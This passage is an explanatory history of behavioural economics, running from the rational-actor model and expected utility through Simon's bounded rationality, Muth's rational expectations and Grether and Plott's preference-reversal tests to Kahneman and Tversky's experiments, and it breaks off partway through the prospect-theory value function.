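# The behavioural economics revolution: how the bounded-rationality critique took hold and what it changed in mainstream economics

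## What did the rational-actor model assume, and why did economists accept it?

Behavioural economics is the branch of economics that uses findings from psychology to explain how people buy, save, trade and take risks. It began as a critique of the rational-actor model, which assumes that people have consistent preferences, form beliefs correctly and choose the best available option. By the 1950s mainstream economics, meaning the work published in the leading general journals and taught in graduate programmes, had settled on this model. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist, objected in the 1950s that people lack the information, time and computing power to choose that way, and coined the term bounded rationality for choice within those limits. In the 1970s two Israeli psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, ran experiments in which people departed from the model in predictable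 ways, and from 1980 the American economist Richard Thaler applied their findings to economics. Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, Kahneman in 2002 and Thaler in 2017.

The model they criticised has five parts, and an economist can hold some of them without the others.

### The five parts

A rational actor has consistent preferences. Given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, she also prefers tea to cocoa. She can therefore rank a whole menu, and economists assign a number, called a utility, to each place in the ranking. Rewording the question does not change her ranking. These conditions do not restrict what she likes. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, lists self-interest as the actor's main motive, and much applied work assumes it, but a consistent altruist also meets the conditions.

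For risky options the model uses expected utility: the utility of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability, and the products added up. If an action leads to outcome x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its value is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the actor takes the action with the highest value. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023), works through a lottery ticket. It costs five euros, one ticket in 10,000 wins, and the winner gets a holiday in Greece and the five euros back. Say the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and the loss of five euros a utility of −7. Buying is then worth 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, which is about −1. If keeping the money has a utility of zero, she should keep it.

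A game that the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer considered in 1728 shows why economists weight utilities rather than sums of money. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails. She receives one écu if that takes one toss, two if it takes two, four if it takes three, and so on, doubling each time. Every possible ending adds half an écu to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, yet nobody sensible would pay a fortune to play. Cramer suggested that the value of money grows more slowly than its amount, perhaps as its square root, which would make the game worth a little under three écus. Economists still explain caution this way. Someone to whom a second thousand matters less than the first will turn down an even bet to win or lose a thousand.

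Beliefs come next. The rational actor revises hers by Bayes's rule, the theorem in probability for combining what one thought before with new evidence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is a hypothesis and E the evidence. Suppose one firm in a hundred is about to fail, and auditors warn 90 per cent of the failing firms but also, wrongly, 9 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 firms, 90 failing and 891 sound ones get a warning. The chance that a warned firm will fail is 90 in 981, or about 9 per cent, and that is the figure a rational investor arrives at.

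Over time, she discounts the future at a constant rate. If c₀, c₁, c₂ are what she consumes this year, next year and the year after, she maximises

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Each further year of delay shrinks a benefit by the same proportion, whenever the year falls, and so her plans survive the passage of time. If in January she would rather have 110 euros on 2 March than 100 on 1 March, she will still choose to wait when 1 March arrives. The economist Irving Fisher, whose 1930 book Thaler credits with the first modern theory of choice over time, doubted that people behave like this. Fisher told of a farmer who never mended a leaky roof: in the rain he could not, and in dry weather there was no leak.

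The last part, rational expectations, is the assumption, proposed by John Muth in 1961, that people's forecasts are right on average, given the information they have. Under this assumption, people can be badly wrong about next year's inflation, but they don't make errors they could have foreseen, such as guessing too low every year when published figures would correct them. This is stronger than assuming that people follow Bayes's rule, since someone can update correctly from an absurd starting point and stay wrong for a long time. Drakopoulos and Katselidis (2017), in *The Relationship between Psychology and Economics*, count rational expectations among the ideas that extended the theory of individual choice to macroeconomics, the study of whole economies.

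### How psychology left the theory

Utility once meant a feeling. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern price theory, described economics as a calculus of pleasure and pain. Ten years later Francis Edgeworth borrowed from psychophysics, the laboratory study of how sensation grows with stimulus, and treated pleasure as a quantity that begins at a threshold and then rises more and more slowly as the stimulus increases. Bruni and Sugden (2007) point out in *The road not taken* that the economics of that generation rested on contemporary experimental psychology.

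Nobody found a way to measure pleasure, though, and around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed that for most purposes economists did not need to. To predict what a shopper will buy, they need only the order of her preferences. Scoring cocoa, coffee and tea as 1, 2 and 3 gives the same predictions as scoring them 1, 50 and 1,000, because the order is the same. The theory therefore does not need amounts of pleasure. Fisher had already written in 1892 that an economist should take the idea of utility "no farther than is serviceable in explaining economic facts". Drakopoulos and Katselidis trace this attitude to positivism, a philosophy whose followers took physics as the model for every science and distrusted whatever they could not measure. Pareto himself was less hostile to psychology than this outcome suggests. Thaler quotes a 1906 passage in which Pareto called psychology the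 evident foundation of every social science and looked forward to a day when its principles would yield social laws, though economists seem not to have waited for that day.

John Hicks and Roy Allen, two British economists, rebuilt the theory of demand on this basis in the 1930s, using only the rate at which a consumer would give up one good for another. Paul Samuelson, then a student at Harvard, went further in 1938 by starting from purchases. His theory required that a shopper who buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B does not, at other prices, buy B when she could have afforded A. This approach was later called revealed preference. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues against classing Samuelson's Harvard work as behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour.

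If utility only summarises choices, then findings about what people feel or how they think are not evidence against the model, so later critics had to show that people's choices broke its rules. Economists also needed a reason other than psychology to believe that preferences are consistent and stable, a problem that Bruni and Sugden identify in both Pareto's time and the present.

### The axioms

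Economists could explain how people choose groceries by assuming only that they rank their options. Expected utility required more than a ranking, because its formula multiplies utilities by probabilities and adds the results, and positions in a ranking cannot be averaged. The theory therefore lost much of its support when economists gave up on measuring utility, and by Moscati's account few still backed it in the early 1940s.

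The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived expected utility theory in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. The proof also gave economists a way to infer utilities from choices, without asking people how they feel about money. An economist can set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 100 euros at 1. If a person is then indifferent between 40 euros for certain and an even chance of 100 euros or nothing, 40 euros has a utility of 0.5 for her.

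The model depends most on a condition that economists came to call the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to a gamble that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise, whatever C is. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Greece to a week in Norway, and she can choose one of two tickets. Both give her a bicycle if a coin lands heads. On tails, one gives her the week in Greece and the other the week in Norway. She should take the Greek ticket, and she should still take it if both tickets gave a piano on heads, because the heads prize is the same either way and gives her no reason to choose between them.

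Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility, as Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. When the Chicago economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage tried to use the theory to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets, Samuelson answered that there was as much to learn about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short commentary on Moscati's article, one sentence in a 1950 letter from Savage changed Samuelson's mind. Savage wrote that if action I never turns out better than action II, and II turns out better than I in some event, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I". Hardly anyone would dispute this when the outcomes are sums of money. When an outcome can itself be a gamble, the same principle becomes the independence axiom.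 By 1952 Samuelson was defending expected utility.

Savage completed the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed that probabilities were known, as in a lottery. Savage showed how to infer them from a person's choices too. For example, someone who would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for the same prize thinks rain is more likely. Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, describes the result as economic man turned into a Bayesian statistician, who maximises expected utility using her own probabilities and revises them by Bayes's rule. The French economist Maurice Allais had published an objection in 1953, but it did little to slow the theory's acceptance.

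Moscati distinguishes between reading expected utility as an account of how people ought to choose and as a description of how they do. Samuelson eventually accepted a claim about the preferences of sane people, which concerns what is rational and is not evidence of how shoppers or investors behave.

### From ideal choice to actual choice

Economists nevertheless used the model to describe behaviour. Thaler's explanation is that models of rational behaviour were the easiest to solve, and he compares this to a physics course that starts with objects in a vacuum. Thaler is a critic of the model, but its admirers say something similar. In its account of his prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) called perfect rationality a "common and fruitful simplification" with which economists had built powerful models of many markets.

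Economists valued the model's wide scope as much as its convenience. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means to pursue competing ends. In *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (2022), Svorenčík and Truc see this definition as an opening for the mathematics of optimisation. The definition also covered nearly everything people do, and Gary Becker of the University of Chicago accepted that scope. In *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976), he wrote that the assumptions of maximising behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences, "used relentlessly and unflinchingly", formed the heart of the approach.

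Maximising means that households, firms and government bureaus each pursue some goal as far as their means allow, whether or not they are aware of doing so. Market equilibrium means that prices, or things that work like prices, coordinate their plans. Becker defined price broadly enough to include time spent in a doctor's waiting room, so a longer wait should reduce demand for treatment as a higher fee would. He also assumed that preferences are stable, because an economist who can appeal to changing tastes can explain anything. These stable preferences concerned basic aspects of life, such as health, prestige, pleasure, benevolence or envy, rather than particular products such as a brand of coffee.

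With these tools Becker analysed crime, marriage, fertility and even the length of life. A heavy smoker might know the risks and still prefer a shorter life to giving up. Becker acknowledged a weakness in the approach. When someone passes up a profitable opportunity, the economist assumes a hidden cost that made it unprofitable, and by assuming enough hidden costs could reconcile any behaviour with the theory. Becker replied that the approach still produced testable predictions, such as that higher wages increase spending on medical care. Many economists came to define their subject by the three assumptions. Behavioral Scientist's *We're All Behavioral Economists Now* (2017) uses Becker's sentence to define the standard economics that behavioural economists opposed.

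### Four defences

Doubts about the model's realism are older than behavioural economics. In 1946 Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, asked business owners how they set output and hired workers. Their answers did not match the textbook account, in which a firm expands until the cost of one more unit equals the revenue from it. Fritz Machlup replied that owners could come close to the textbook result by intuition. Over the following decades economists developed four standard replies to such doubts.

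Friedman made the as-if argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He held that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiard player does no trigonometry, yet an observer can predict the shots very well by supposing that the player makes them as if he knew the formulas. Firms may likewise behave as if they had calculated the most profitable output.

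Friedman thought an assumption could work in some cases and fail in others, and he considered a statement of where it works to be part of the theory. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather.

By Thaler's recollection, one defence of the model became common in the 1980s, mostly in seminars and seldom in print. The psychologists' subjects had typically answered a hypothetical question once, and defenders argued that people would choose as the model predicts if they were paid real money and allowed to practise.

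Other economists, often in answer to Simon, argued that if mistakes are random, they cancel out across a large population, because some buyers pay slightly too much and others slightly too little. The model can then be right about the total even if it is wrong about almost every individual.

Some economists defended the model by arguing that competition penalises mistakes. Friedman wrote of "natural selection" among firms, in which those that make profitable decisions, whether by calculation, habit or luck, gain the resources to grow, and the rest lose theirs. In financial markets, when a trader misprices a share, someone better informed profits by trading against them, which pushes the price back.

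Friedman also argued that critics of the model had to produce another hypothesis that predicted better over as wide a range of cases. Showing that businessmen do not think as the theory supposes was not enough. No such alternative had gained wide acceptance by 1953, and Friedman counted this as strong indirect evidence for the model.

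## What was Herbert Simon's critique, and why did economics set it aside?

Two years after Friedman asked the model's critics for a better hypothesis, Simon published one. It grew out of a puzzle he met as a student in 1934 and 1935, when he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two bodies agreed on the aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervisors. The textbook advice was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the officials could not follow this advice because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either use. The public works manager saw a playground as a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation manager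 saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

### Good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that a rational actor would have to know every possible outcome of every option and, usually, its probability. He knew of no evidence that people make the necessary calculations in any complicated situation. His alternative, which he soon named satisficing, relied on what he called casual empiricism.

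In Simon's example, someone selling a house starts with an aspiration level of $15,000, the lowest price she would find satisfactory. Offers arrive one at a time, and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She takes the first that reaches her level. If good offers come easily, her level rises, and if weeks go by without one, it falls, so that eventually some offer will be satisfactory. A more persistent seller may look for buyers elsewhere before lowering her level.

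One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon answered that the seller may never have both offers at the same time.

In an appendix he worked out what a perfectly rational seller would do. Her lowest acceptable price should equal the average price she can expect if she refuses the current offer and chooses optimally afterwards. Suppose one offer comes each week, equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and she must sell by the third week. In the third week she takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so in the second week she should refuse anything below $15,000. This earns her $16,000 on average if she reaches the second week, so in the first week she should refuse anything below $16,000. Following these rules, she can expect an average of $16,500 overall.

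To find these prices, she has to know the odds of every offer in every future week. Simon's more "bumbling" seller starts high, watches the offers and lowers her price by feel. If she asks for $17,000 in the first week and $16,500 in the second, then takes any offer in the third, she averages about $16,300, less than $200 below the best plan's average. If she starts at $25,000 and lowers her price too slowly, she has to take whatever she is offered in the third week and averages $15,000. How well satisficing works depends heavily on where the aspiration level starts.

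Satisficing also works when options differ in qualities that are hard to weigh against each other. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no idea how much salary a better climate is worth. The rational-actor model still requires her to rank the jobs. Simon's job-hunter sets a minimum for each quality and accepts the first job that meets them all. Simon tried a similar approach on chess. There are roughly 10²⁴ legal ways to play eight moves by each side from a middle-game position. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

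### The environment and the procedure

Simon's 1956 sequel, in a psychology journal, turned from the chooser to her surroundings. He imagined an animal searching a maze for food and for whatever else it needs. In a simplified version, the animal wanders at random and can pass 50 junctions without eating. If one junction in ten has food, its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.9⁵⁰, about half of one per cent. If one in a hundred has food, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60 per cent. Wandering at random is adequate in the first maze and disastrous in the second, so nobody can judge the rule without knowing the maze. Simon later compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

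The paper also bears on Friedman's claim that competition selects firms that maximise. In *Simon's Models of My Life*, Collins (2012) quotes Simon's remark that natural selection satisfices, because survivors need only be fitter than the competitors they beat. A firm can therefore stay in business for decades while far from the optimum, if its rivals are no closer to it.

Simon drew a related contrast in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Behaviour is substantively rational when it is the right means to a goal in the given circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Finding the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional limits is a substantive problem, which an economist can solve from prices and a table of nutrients without studying the eater. Simon thought this was how economists had managed without psychology. But a traveller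 looking for the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60,000 trillion possible routes, too many to compare. What matters then is whether she has a sensible method for finding a good route, and an economist has to know that method to predict which one she will take.

### The other early critics

Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University), where he and his colleagues went into companies to watch how people made decisions. He and DeWitt Dearborn gave executives a description of a company and asked them to name its main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly named sales, while manufacturing executives named internal organisation. Richard Cyert and James March developed the company studies into a theory, published in 1963, in which firms pursue targets and build up "organizational slack", the gap between what they achieve and what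 they could achieve. Because of this slack, two firms can respond differently to the same rise in costs, and an economist cannot predict either response from the market alone.

*The Rise of Behavioural Economics* (Geiger, 2015) uses the historian Esther-Mirjam Sent's term "old behavioural economics" for such work, to distinguish it from the programme that grew from the work of Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler. Its practitioners built theories from evidence instead of starting from the rational-actor model. George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, developed an index of consumer sentiment in the 1940s and used surveys to explain changes in household spending, which he thought depended on people's willingness to buy as well as on their income. At Oxford, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported in 1939 that firms often set prices by adding a fixed mark-up to their direct costs.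 At the University of Stirling, Brian Loasby later wrote about how managers decide when they are largely ignorant of the future. These groups all opposed the rational-actor model but shared no method, and a survey of households could not test the findings of a case study of one firm.

### Muth's reply

The theory that eventually won came from Simon's own research team. In the 1950s he, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth looked for a rule that a factory could use to set output and employment when future orders were uncertain. The general problem was too hard to compute, so they assumed that costs rise with the square of the error. Suppose a factory makes x units, orders turn out to be s, and the cost of the mismatch is (x − s)². The average cost is then

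(x − m)² + v

where m is the average of the possible orders and v, their variance, measures how widely they are spread. The manager cannot change v, so she should produce m. She needs one average forecast and can ignore the other details of the odds.

Simon saw this as satisficing by the researchers themselves, who had found the best answer to a simplified problem, hoping it would be a good answer to the real one. Muth took it as a model of how rational people deal with uncertainty, and built on it in his 1961 article on rational expectations. He complained there that economists' models of change over time "do not assume enough rationality", and Simon understood the article as a reply to him.

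A simple market shows Muth's reasoning. Suppose buyers take 100 − p tonnes of wheat at price p, and farmers grow as many tonnes as the price they expect. If they expect last year's price, and that was 60, they grow 60 tonnes and the price falls to 40. Next year they grow 40 tonnes and the price returns to 60. Their forecast is wrong every year, and anyone who understood the market could predict the error. Only a forecast of 50 proves correct. Muth proposed that economists assume farmers make this forecast, the one the economists' own theory implies.

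Few economists noticed Muth's article at first. According to the Cato Institute, he could not find a journal for a third article on the subject, and he moved to Michigan State and then Indiana University. About a decade after the first article appeared, Robert Lucas, who had taught at Carnegie, and Thomas Sargent made rational expectations central to macroeconomics.

Simon was by then moving away from economics. Since the mid-1950s he had worked with Allen Newell on computer programs that solve problems by selective search. Fiori (2011), in *Forms of Bounded Rationality*, argues that Simon's bounded rationality makes sense only in light of this work on artificial intelligence. Simon also got on badly with Carnegie's economists. In his autobiography he recalled heckling them about their "ridiculous assumptions of human omniscience", and he thought they saw him as the chief obstacle to building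 up economics at the school. In the 1970s he left the business school for the psychology department. He wrote that his economist friends had given up on him, "consigning me to psychology or some other distant wasteland".

Simon won the Nobel prize in 1978 for research on decision-making within economic organisations, but the award did not persuade economists to accept satisficing. Sent (2005), in *Simplifying Herbert Simon*, thinks historians should look more closely at the attempts to make this unorthodox economist acceptable to the prize committee.

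### Why economists passed it over

Simon accepted in his Nobel lecture that nobody beats "something with nothing", but argued that he had alternatives to offer. He listed nine sets of theories of the firm that departed from perfect rationality, some of which fitted the evidence well. To explain executive pay, for instance, he assumed only that managers earn a fixed multiple of what their immediate subordinates earn. If each manager supervises ten people and earns 50 per cent more than they do, a firm ten times larger has one more layer and pays its chief 50 per cent more. Lucas had needed special assumptions about the distribution of managerial talent to explain the pattern of pay from profit maximisation.

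Simon had a usable model, then, but not a general one, and he conceded that the theories on his list did not yet form a coherent whole. To predict what the house seller will accept, an economist using Simon's model has to find out where her aspiration level starts and how fast it falls, whereas one using the rational-actor model needs to know only her goal and the offers she can expect. Simon also admitted that he had no theory of which option a person examines first when options do not arrive in a set order, as in chess.

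Simon's refusal to describe people as optimisers probably did more to put economists off. In 1961 the Chicago economist George Stigler published a theory of search in which a buyer of second-hand cars, for example, keeps looking until another inquiry costs more than it is likely to save. Economists could now explain, without giving up maximisation, why people stop searching early. A perfectly rational house seller also sets a minimum price, takes the first offer that meets it and lowers it as time runs out, so an observer may be unable to tell her from a satisficer. Simon objected that Stigler had made the calculation harder, since the buyer must also work out the value of searching further. This hardly mattered to economists who accepted the as-if argument, which did not claim that buyers actually do the sums. Geiger attributes part of Kahneman and Tversky's later popularity to their milder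 criticism, which kept the framework in which people value outcomes, weight them and choose the option with the highest total.

Simon attacked the as-if argument. He pointed out that Friedman's vacuum formula works for a falling ball only because air resistance is so slight that the assumption of a vacuum is nearly true. He also noted that economists had less evidence for maximisation than they supposed. Becker had shown in 1962 that demand falls when prices rise even if people choose almost at random. If households spend a random share of their income on bread, doubling its price halves the amount that the average household buys. Simon concluded that downward-sloping demand is no evidence of maximising. But the example also gave economists a reason to ignore him, since anyone who only wanted to predict bread sales would have gained nothing by switching theories.

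Better experiments might have helped Simon's critique. He cited one in which people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent Xs and 30 per cent Os. Always guessing X is right 70 per cent of the time, but most people guess X only about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right on just 58 per cent of their guesses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Such tests compare behaviour with an exact standard, and other researchers can repeat them cheaply. Most of the Carnegie evidence about firms came from case studies, which were slow and expensive, and Simon said no one yet knew how to use them for a formal test. That weakness helps to explain why the old programme did not spread, though experiments alone would not have answered the economists who cared only about totals.

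Simon's own account of the first fifteen years of neglect gives more weight to mathematics than to rational expectations. Mathematics supplied two generations of theorists with absorbing problems and let them put off "the inelegancies of the real world". Rational expectations is a poor explanation for those years, since economists ignored Muth for most of them too. It mattered later, in the 1970s, when macroeconomists wanted a theory of how people forecast and Muth's required no psychology. Simon replied that rational expectations is strictly optimal only when the loss from errors rises with their square. He suggested the more modest name "consistent expectations", which did not catch on.

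### The phrase changes its meaning

Economists eventually adopted Simon's vocabulary. Klaes and Sent (2005), in *A Conceptual History of the Emergence of Bounded Rationality*, trace its predecessors to "limited intelligence" in 1840. Simon wrote of "limited" and "approximate" rationality before he settled on "bounded rationality" in 1957.

Sargent used the phrase in the title of a 1993 book on macroeconomics, which described bounded rationality as a movement to make the people in models "behave more like econometricians". These people do not know how the economy works, so they estimate it from past data and revise their estimates. In the wheat market, farmers might forecast the average of past prices. After one year at 60 and one at 40, they forecast 50, the price turns out to be 50, and they keep forecasting 50. Sargent asked whether people who learn will arrive at rational expectations.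 Simon had wanted to know how people manage without such calculations, but the people in Sargent's models do more statistics than most real people do.

Game theorists, encouraged by the mathematician Robert Aumann, used the term "bounded rationality" in another way. Suppose two players meet 100 times. Each time, they do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but either can gain by cheating. Perfectly rational players cheat in the last round, when no one can retaliate. Knowing this, they also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the players cannot keep count of the rounds, this reasoning fails and cooperation can survive. Sent observes that bounded rationality lets game theorists reach solutions that they want but cannot derive from fully rational players, and she sees this as using Simon's ideas to strengthen the mainstream he criticized.

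The new behavioural economists, whose circle Simon left in the mid-1980s, also changed the meaning of bounded rationality. Geiger notes that they treat it as a departure from the rational-actor model, whereas Simon meant it to replace that model, including its standard of what counts as a rational choice.

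## What did psychologists' experiments show, and why did economists start to believe them?

Simon argued that nobody could choose as the rational-actor model required, but he had little evidence of people breaking its axioms. Maurice Allais had found a way to get people, including Savage, to break them two years before Simon's 1955 article.

### Allais's lotteries

Allais asked people to imagine two decisions. The first was between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Many people choose the certain 100 million in the first and the chance of 500 million in the second.

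Nobody who maximises expected utility can make both choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Anyone who prefers the certain 100 million must have

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100)

which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500). Anyone who prefers the 10 per cent chance of 500 million must have 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100). No utilities can satisfy both conditions, however cautious the person is.

Savage showed where the inconsistency lies by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions:

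| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble with a 1 per cent chance of nothing | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 11 per cent chance of 100 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 per cent chance of 500 million | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each decision, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you choose, so under the independence axiom they should not affect the choice. Without them, the two decisions are identical.

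Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when he first met Allais's problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he wrote that he changed his mind after laying out the lottery tickets in a table, and he treated his original answer as a mistake. That is a fair reply if expected utility is a guide to good decisions, but it doesn't help an economist who uses the theory to predict the behaviour of people who never draw up the table. Still, few theorists tried to build an alternative over the next 25 years, and Allais's problem was easy to dismiss because the fortunes in it were imaginary.

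Much later, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put a similar problem to 156 money managers. The managers could take $25,000 whatever the stock market did the next day, or a gamble that paid $75,000 if the Dow Jones index rose more than 35 points, nothing if it rose 30 to 35 points and $25,000 otherwise. Sixty-eight per cent took the certain $25,000. The researchers then removed the $25,000 that both options paid when the index rose less than 30 points, and 77 per cent chose the gamble. More than half of the managers made the inconsistent pair of choices, although they handled risk for a living.

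### A higher price for the bet they turned down

At the University of Michigan in the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards tested Savage's theory in the laboratory. He and his students treated the theory as the standard of correct choice and measured how far people fell short of it. Two of those students, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, found in 1971 that people sometimes chose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

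Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Each was worth about $3.85 on average. Participants chose which bet they would rather play, and later put a price on each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

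Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. By her own prices, the long shot is worth more to her, so she should have chosen it. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people who choose between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

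David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at the California Institute of Technology, did not believe that preference reversal mattered for economics. They wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible explanations for the reversals, including unmotivated participants, confusion, and the experimenters being psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving their subjects.

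Their design dealt with these one at a time. They recruited students from economics and political science classes, let them say they were indifferent, and paid one group a flat fee and another according to its decisions. They paid the second group for only one decision, drawn at random at the end, so that nobody would get richer or take more risks as the experiment went on.

To get honest prices, the experimenters asked each student for the lowest amount she would accept for a bet, then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she played it. A student who values a bet at $4 gains nothing by asking $5, because she will then miss any offer between $4 and $5. In a further experiment, some students gave the amount they considered equivalent to the bet, with no mention of selling, in case the word made them haggle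 out of habit.

The reversals persisted despite all of this. Students who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time when they were on a flat fee and 70 per cent of the time when they played for money. Students who chose the long shot made the opposite reversal only about 10 per cent of the time on a flat fee and 13 per cent when playing for money. If the students had simply been careless, they should have made both kinds of reversal at similar rates.

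Economists went on arguing about which axiom the students had broken. In the 1980s Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, pointed out that the random-offer method is guaranteed to reveal people's true prices only if they obey the independence axiom. The reversals might therefore be another breach of independence rather than evidence of circular preferences. Expected utility theory fails in either case. Collins and James (2015) note that the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method, though Grether reduced them in a 1996 study with James Cox.

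### Errors with a direction

Kahneman and Tversky, who began working together at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem around 1969, first studied how people judge probabilities. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they described three heuristics, or rules of thumb. People judge whether something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member, a heuristic called representativeness. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and they estimate quantities by adjusting, usually too little, from whatever number they start with. Kahneman and Tversky thought these rules usually work well but lead to predictable errors.

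In one of their experiments, participants read short descriptions of men whom the researchers said they had picked at random from 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One group learned that 70 of the 100 were engineers, the other that only 30 were. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a man was an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first group as in the second ((70/30) ÷ (30/70)), however informative his description was. The two groups gave nearly the same estimates.

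One description gave no clue to the man's job. He was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. People in both groups put the chance that he was an engineer at about 50 per cent, when it should have been 70 in one group and 30 in the other. People who received no description gave the correct 70 and 30, so the useless description had made the others ignore numbers they knew how to use.

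An investor who reasons this way about the auditors' warnings described earlier will ignore how few firms fail and conclude that a firm that receives a warning probably will. Many investors could easily make this mistake at once, and their errors would all be in the same direction.

### Three thousand for certain

Kahneman and Tversky then turned from judgments to choices. Their 1979 article *Prospect Theory* reported what Israeli students and staff said they would do if offered various sums of money. The sums were hypothetical but large; 3,000 Israeli pounds was about a family's monthly income.

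Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the certain 3,000, although the gamble is worth 3,200 on average. The same people then chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000.

Caution could explain the popularity of the certain 3,000, but it cannot explain both majorities. If the utility of nothing is 0, anyone who takes the certain 3,000 must have

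u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000)

and anyone who takes the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 must have

0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000)

Dividing both sides of this last line by 0.25 gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000), the opposite of the previous inequality. The odds of 25 and 20 per cent are the original odds of 100 and 80 per cent divided by four, as if someone had to win a one-in-four draw before choosing between the certain 3,000 and the gamble. Under the independence axiom, the draw should make no difference to the choice.

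Kahneman and Tversky also ran a two-stage version of the experiment. They told people that they had a 75 per cent chance of leaving with nothing and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. People had to choose before the first stage began. Overall, the options offered a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, yet 78 per cent chose the 3,000. They apparently ignored the first stage, which both options shared, and considered only the second.

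In another pair of problems, Kahneman and Tversky offered people the same final outcomes from different starting amounts. Some people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between a certain total of 1,500 and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Of those who started with 1,000, 84 per cent took the certain 1,500, but of those who started with 2,000, 69 per cent gambled.

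### The formula

Kahneman and Tversky kept the form of expected utility but changed both of its parts. A value function, v, replaces utility and applies to gains and losses from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. A weighting function, w, converts each probability into a weight that reflects its influence on the choice.

In 1979 they described the shape of these functions without giving exact formulas. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sums of money. For a gain of x, the value function with the median estimates is

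v(x) = x^0.88

and for a loss of x it is

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

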